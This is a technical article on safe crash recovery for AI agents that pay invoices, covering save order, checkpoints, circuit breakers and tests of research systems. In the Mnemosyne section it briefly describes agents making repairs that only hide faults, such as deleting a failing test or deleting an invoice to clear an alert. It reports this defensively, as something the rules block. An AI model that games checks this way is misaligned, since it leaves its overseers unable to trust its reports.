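Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish pessimistic logging, where the program waits for each save before anyone outside can see the consequences, from optimistic logging, where it saves in the background. LangGraph's "sync" mode is much like pessimistic logging. Waiting for each save makes recovery simpler.

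No order of steps makes the save and the payment a single atomic act. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes database changes from external actions, such as emails and payments, for agents that share a database. An agent's database changes can all appear at the same moment, but its emails and payments go out one by one, and cancelling the database changes doesn't recall them. The two can even happen in different orders, with email 1 sent before email 2 but the database change for email 2 appearing first.

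The harness can, however, postpone the irreversible part. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent works on local data that the system can restore, while its outside effects wait in a queue. The system releases them only after checking the whole transaction against the user's intention, the agent's permissions and the current policy. If the agent discovers halfway through that invoice A is a fake, the system can drop the queued payment. Once the payment has left the queue, the system can only compensate for it, for example by asking for the money back.

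### Seven steps for invoice A

These requirements lead to the following order:

1. Save the intention. The harness writes the exact request, its idempotency key and the approval to the log, and marks A as "prepared".
2. Check the circuit breaker. In one local transaction, the harness confirms that the breaker is closed and the approval still valid, adds $500 to the day's total and changes the mark to "sending".
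3. Send the request to the bank with the saved key.
4. Save the bank's answer in the log.
5. Save a checkpoint that lists A as paid and includes the newest hash and the counters.
6. Anchor the log by sending its length and newest hash to the accounting firm.
7. Reconcile the log with the bank's records.

The harness should check after the save, just before sending, because an earlier check could be out of date by the time the request is sent. The manager might have withdrawn the approval, or another agent might have used up the daily limit. During recovery, the "prepared" mark proves that the request was never sent, while "sending" means that it may have been.

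The harness must write the checkpoint after the bank responds. If the checkpoint listed invoice A as paid before then and the bank refused the payment, the agent would skip an unpaid invoice. The harness should write the checkpoint before it anchors the log, because it rejects any checkpoint that describes a shorter log than the one anchored with the accounting firm. If it anchored first and crashed before writing the checkpoint, it would reject its own newest checkpoint as an old one restored by an intruder.

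This order leaves one opening for an intruder. Until step 6, nobody outside knows about the payment of A, so the intruder can delete its entries and restore the previous checkpoint without contradicting any anchor. For large payments, the harness can save and anchor an extra checkpoint just before step 3, which requires one more network exchange.

### A crash at every gap

Suppose the process dies at some point during the payment of A and a new one takes over.

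| Crash | The workflow's record | The bank may show | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 finishes | Nothing about a payment of A | Nothing | Starts A again, with a new request from the model if necessary |
| Between 1 and 2 | A prepared | Nothing | Checks the approval and payment details, then continues with step 2 |
| Between 2 and 3 | A sending, $500 counted | Nothing | Treats A as uncertain |
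| Between 3 and 4 | A sending, $500 counted | A paid, pending, refused or missing | Treats A as uncertain |
| Between 4 and 5 | A paid in the log, unpaid in the checkpoint | A paid | Updates the checkpoint from the log and sends nothing |
| Between 5 and 6 | A paid in both | A paid | Sends the missing anchor |
| Between 6 and 7 | A paid in both, and anchored | A paid | Waits for the next reconciliation |

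The record is the same whether the crash came just before or just after sending, so recovery must follow the same rule in both cases. If the bank still holds the key, the harness resends the saved request with that key. Otherwise, it waits until the bank can no longer carry out the original request, then looks up the payment. Meanwhile, the $500 stays in the day's total.

During recovery, the new process should first verify the log and compare it with the anchor, then resolve the uncertain payments, then restore the counters and unused approvals, and only then let the agent continue. Zhang's Agent libOS resolves outside effects before it discards old reservations of approvals, because a request may never have been sent and its approval may still be available. It also lets only one process run the recovery at a time.

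These rules work for payments because each payment has fixed fields and a key. A database conversion that an agent runs with its own code may have neither. If the agent stops halfway through such a task, Balakrishnan and colleagues let it read its own log, run exploratory code to find out how far it got, and then finish the work or reverse it. In a test with a long file-checking task, the agent resumed without repeating any work. But the researchers can't guarantee that a model's judgement will restore a clean state, so this method shouldn't be used to decide whether to send money again. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a similar but untested method. It would also discard only the state that depends on a failed step, so if the payment of A failed, the agent would keep its finished work on B and C.

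### A checkpoint that fails its hash check

Suppose the bank has paid all three invoices, the log has one record for each, and the accounting firm holds "3, e05d". After a restart, the authentication tag on the newest checkpoint doesn't match. The harness opens the circuit breaker, keeps a copy of the damaged checkpoint for investigators and verifies the log.

If the log is intact and its third hash is e05d, only the checkpoint is damaged. The harness can rebuild it from the log, with A, B and C marked as paid. The breaker should still stay open until a person finds out what changed the checkpoint.

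The situation is worse if the log also fails, for example at record 3. The newest checkpoint that passes is then the one saved after B was paid, which lists C as unpaid. An agent that resumed from it would request another $800 for C. The harness should instead treat everything after record 2 as uncertain and use its read-only login to ask the bank for all payments since that record. Here, the bank lists C as paid. The harness must also take the day's total from the bank, because the older checkpoint gives $1,700 and the correct total is $2,500.

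### A breaker that opens while a payment is in flight

Suppose an unexplained payment on the bank's list opens the breaker just after the harness has sent the payment of B, when C is prepared but not yet sent. C fails the check in step 2, so the harness does not send it. B has already passed that check, so the harness still carries out steps 4 to 7 for B.

If opening the breaker uses the same lock as step 2, the harness either marks each payment as "sending" before the breaker opens or refuses it. Without the lock, the breaker could open after a payment passes the check, and the harness could then mark and send the payment anyway.

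A crash at this point changes the usual recovery rule. The new process finds B marked as "sending" and the breaker open. Resending B with its original key can't cause a second payment, but if the first request never arrived, resending would make the payment while the breaker is meant to block all payments. The new process should therefore only ask the bank about B. If the bank can't give a final answer, B stays unresolved.

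### When recovery must stop for a person

Software following these rules can settle most crashes by itself. It should stop and ask a person in these cases:

- The outcome of a request is unknown, and the bank offers neither a valid key nor a reliable status query.
- The payment details or the approval have changed since the harness saved the request.
- The log, the checkpoint and the anchor disagree in a way that the harness can't explain from a crash.
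- The bank lists a payment that the log doesn't contain.
- The breaker opened because of something the agent did.
- A refund or other compensating action has failed for good.

If only the payment of A is uncertain, the agent can pause that payment and continue with B and C, as long as they don't depend on A and the limits still count A's $500. If the log is in doubt, every payment has to wait.

A person may also have to step in when recovery works but the agent's plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

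### Agent libOS blocks uncertain repeats

Few agent systems deal with these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

Agent libOS is a software layer that runs agents and controls what they may do. Before each outside call, it reserves the approval and the budget and records the call it is about to make, all in one database transaction. It checks the permissions again just before sending the call. Afterwards it classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and then settles the budget.

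After a crash, the software never automatically resends a request whose outcome is uncertain. It doesn't treat a timeout, a missing answer or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened. It may request a receipt from the service, but only if the developer has supplied a function for this. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, the approval counts as used, and the task is marked "needs_attention". This rule is stricter than the one in the crash table, which allows a retry with the original key. The stricter rule protects a company whose bank handles keys badly, but more invoices will wait for a person.

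Zhang tests the protocol but does not prove that each effect happens exactly once. In the most relevant test, worker processes crashed at six points in the protocol while a separate ledger recorded what the simulated service had received. In all six cases, the ledger contained at most one request after the restart, and uncertain work remained blocked. In another test, the software recovered all 1,000 pending effects from a history of 100,000.

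Tests with a real model covered only 12 runs across four kinds of task, all using one model and simulated or local services. The agent completed every run without a safety violation or a duplicate request. One kind of task required it to issue a single partial refund through a web page, with a restart during the task.

The software doesn't reverse effects outside the workflow, and an administrator with access to its database can alter the records. A company that used it for payments would still need to anchor the records somewhere the company doesn't control.

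### Mnemosyne admits actions by fixed rules

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) treats everything a model writes as a proposal. A program checks each proposal against fixed rules and the current state, and adds it to a log of committed transitions only if it passes. The software derives the current state by replaying the log, skipping entries that later ones cancelled or replaced.

Requests to outside services go through an outbox, a table of messages waiting to be sent. The software saves the accepted transition and the request in one database transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. A separate sender then delivers the request with its key. In a worked example, an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit a second time under a new provider key. The rules reject it because the log already contains a request for the same deposit.

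The main theorem states that the committed log always satisfies the rules, however bad the model's proposals are. This holds because the log starts out valid and only the checking program, which adds only valid entries, can add to it. The guarantee therefore depends on the rules covering every relevant danger and on the code offering no way around the check. Chang and Geng tested the boundary but didn't formally verify the code.

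Another theorem concerns repairs that only hide a problem, such as deleting a failing test. The rules allow a repair only if it resolves the original fault or leaves the evidence of that fault in place. In the matching benchmark, a system without this rule accepted 20 repairs that destroyed evidence, while Mnemosyne rejected all 20 and accepted all eight valid repairs. Such a rule would stop the invoice agent from clearing an overdue-payment alert by deleting the invoice.

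The researchers also gave four language models the same ten scenarios in which a task had gone wrong partway through. The program accepted 24 of the 40 proposed responses and rejected 16, and no invalid change reached the log. In 12 further scenarios, a new failure interrupted a repair. The program rejected every outdated repair and lost none of the reported failures. The checks reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%. Because the researchers wrote both the rules and most of the test cases, these results show that the program applies its rules, but not that another company's rules would be complete.

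None of the tests covers the most dangerous gap in the payment of A. According to the paper's supplement, the tests leave out sends that fail after the intention is saved, timeouts, late answers and duplicate effects at the service. For those cases, Mnemosyne is so far only a design.

Its replay does include a useful check for damage to the log. Each entry contains the state before and after the change, and the state before must equal the state after the previous entry. An intruder who altered both states consistently would go undetected, so the check doesn't replace a hash chain.

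### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a crash. Suppose an agent analyses documents in an environment whose complete snapshot takes ten seconds to save, and the process crashes at a random moment once per 100 hours of running. On average, each crash loses half the interval between checkpoints.

| Interval | Writing time per 100 hours | Repeated work per crash | Total |
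|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 minutes | 0.5 minutes | about 1,000 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 22 minutes | 22.5 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| 5 hours | 3 minutes | 150 minutes | 153 minutes |

If w is the time to write a checkpoint, M the average time between crashes and t the interval, the total cost per crash is:

wM/t + t/2

The time lost is lowest when its two parts are equal, at t = √(2wM). With w = 10 seconds and M = 360,000 seconds, t is about 2,683 seconds, or 45 minutes.

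This calculation assumes that repeating work only wastes time. If the agent also pays invoices, a 45-minute gap without any other record could mean paying dozens of them again. The remedy is to log every payment and save the large snapshot less often. Elnozahy and colleagues give this as a main advantage of logging, since a program that logs its inputs doesn't need a resource-intensive checkpoint before each output. After a crash, the harness restores the snapshot and reads the finished payments from the log instead of repeating them.

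An agent that only pays invoices has little state, so it can save a checkpoint after every payment. If each checkpoint took 50 milliseconds, saving one for each of 200 payments would add ten seconds to the day.

### A recovery drill

A company can test whether its workflow follows this order by deliberately breaking the workflow. This requires a test account or a simulated bank that keeps its own ledger, and a way to pause the harness between steps.

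The drill begins with crashes. For each row of the crash table, the tester starts the payment of A, has the operating system kill the process at that row's gap, then restarts it and lets it finish. The gap between steps 3 and 4 needs four runs, one for each case: the bank pays A, never receives the request, pays much later or refuses. The other six gaps need one run each, for a total of ten. The tester should then repeat all ten runs and kill the process a second time during recovery, because a recovery program can also leave work half-finished.

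Other faults need their own runs:

| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Two servers receive the approval of B at the same moment | One payment of $1,200 |
| The bank's answer for A arrives twice | One payment, counted once towards the daily limit |
| The bank receives the request for A twice | One payment |
| Somebody changes B to $1,020 in the log | The harness refuses to resume and opens the breaker |
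| Somebody restores all of this morning's files | The harness refuses to resume because the accounting firm knows a longer log |
| The breaker opens while B is in flight, and the process dies | No new payment request, and B settled by a status query or left for a person |

After each run, the tester compares the bank's ledger with the workflow's log item by item. A correct final message from the agent isn't enough, because runs with duplicate effects in the *Nexus* tests still produced the right output. A run fails unless every invoice has exactly one payment or appears on a list of open items that a person will receive.

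The company should repeat the drill whenever it updates the agent framework, changes a payment tool or switches banks, because any of these can change what runs again after a crash.
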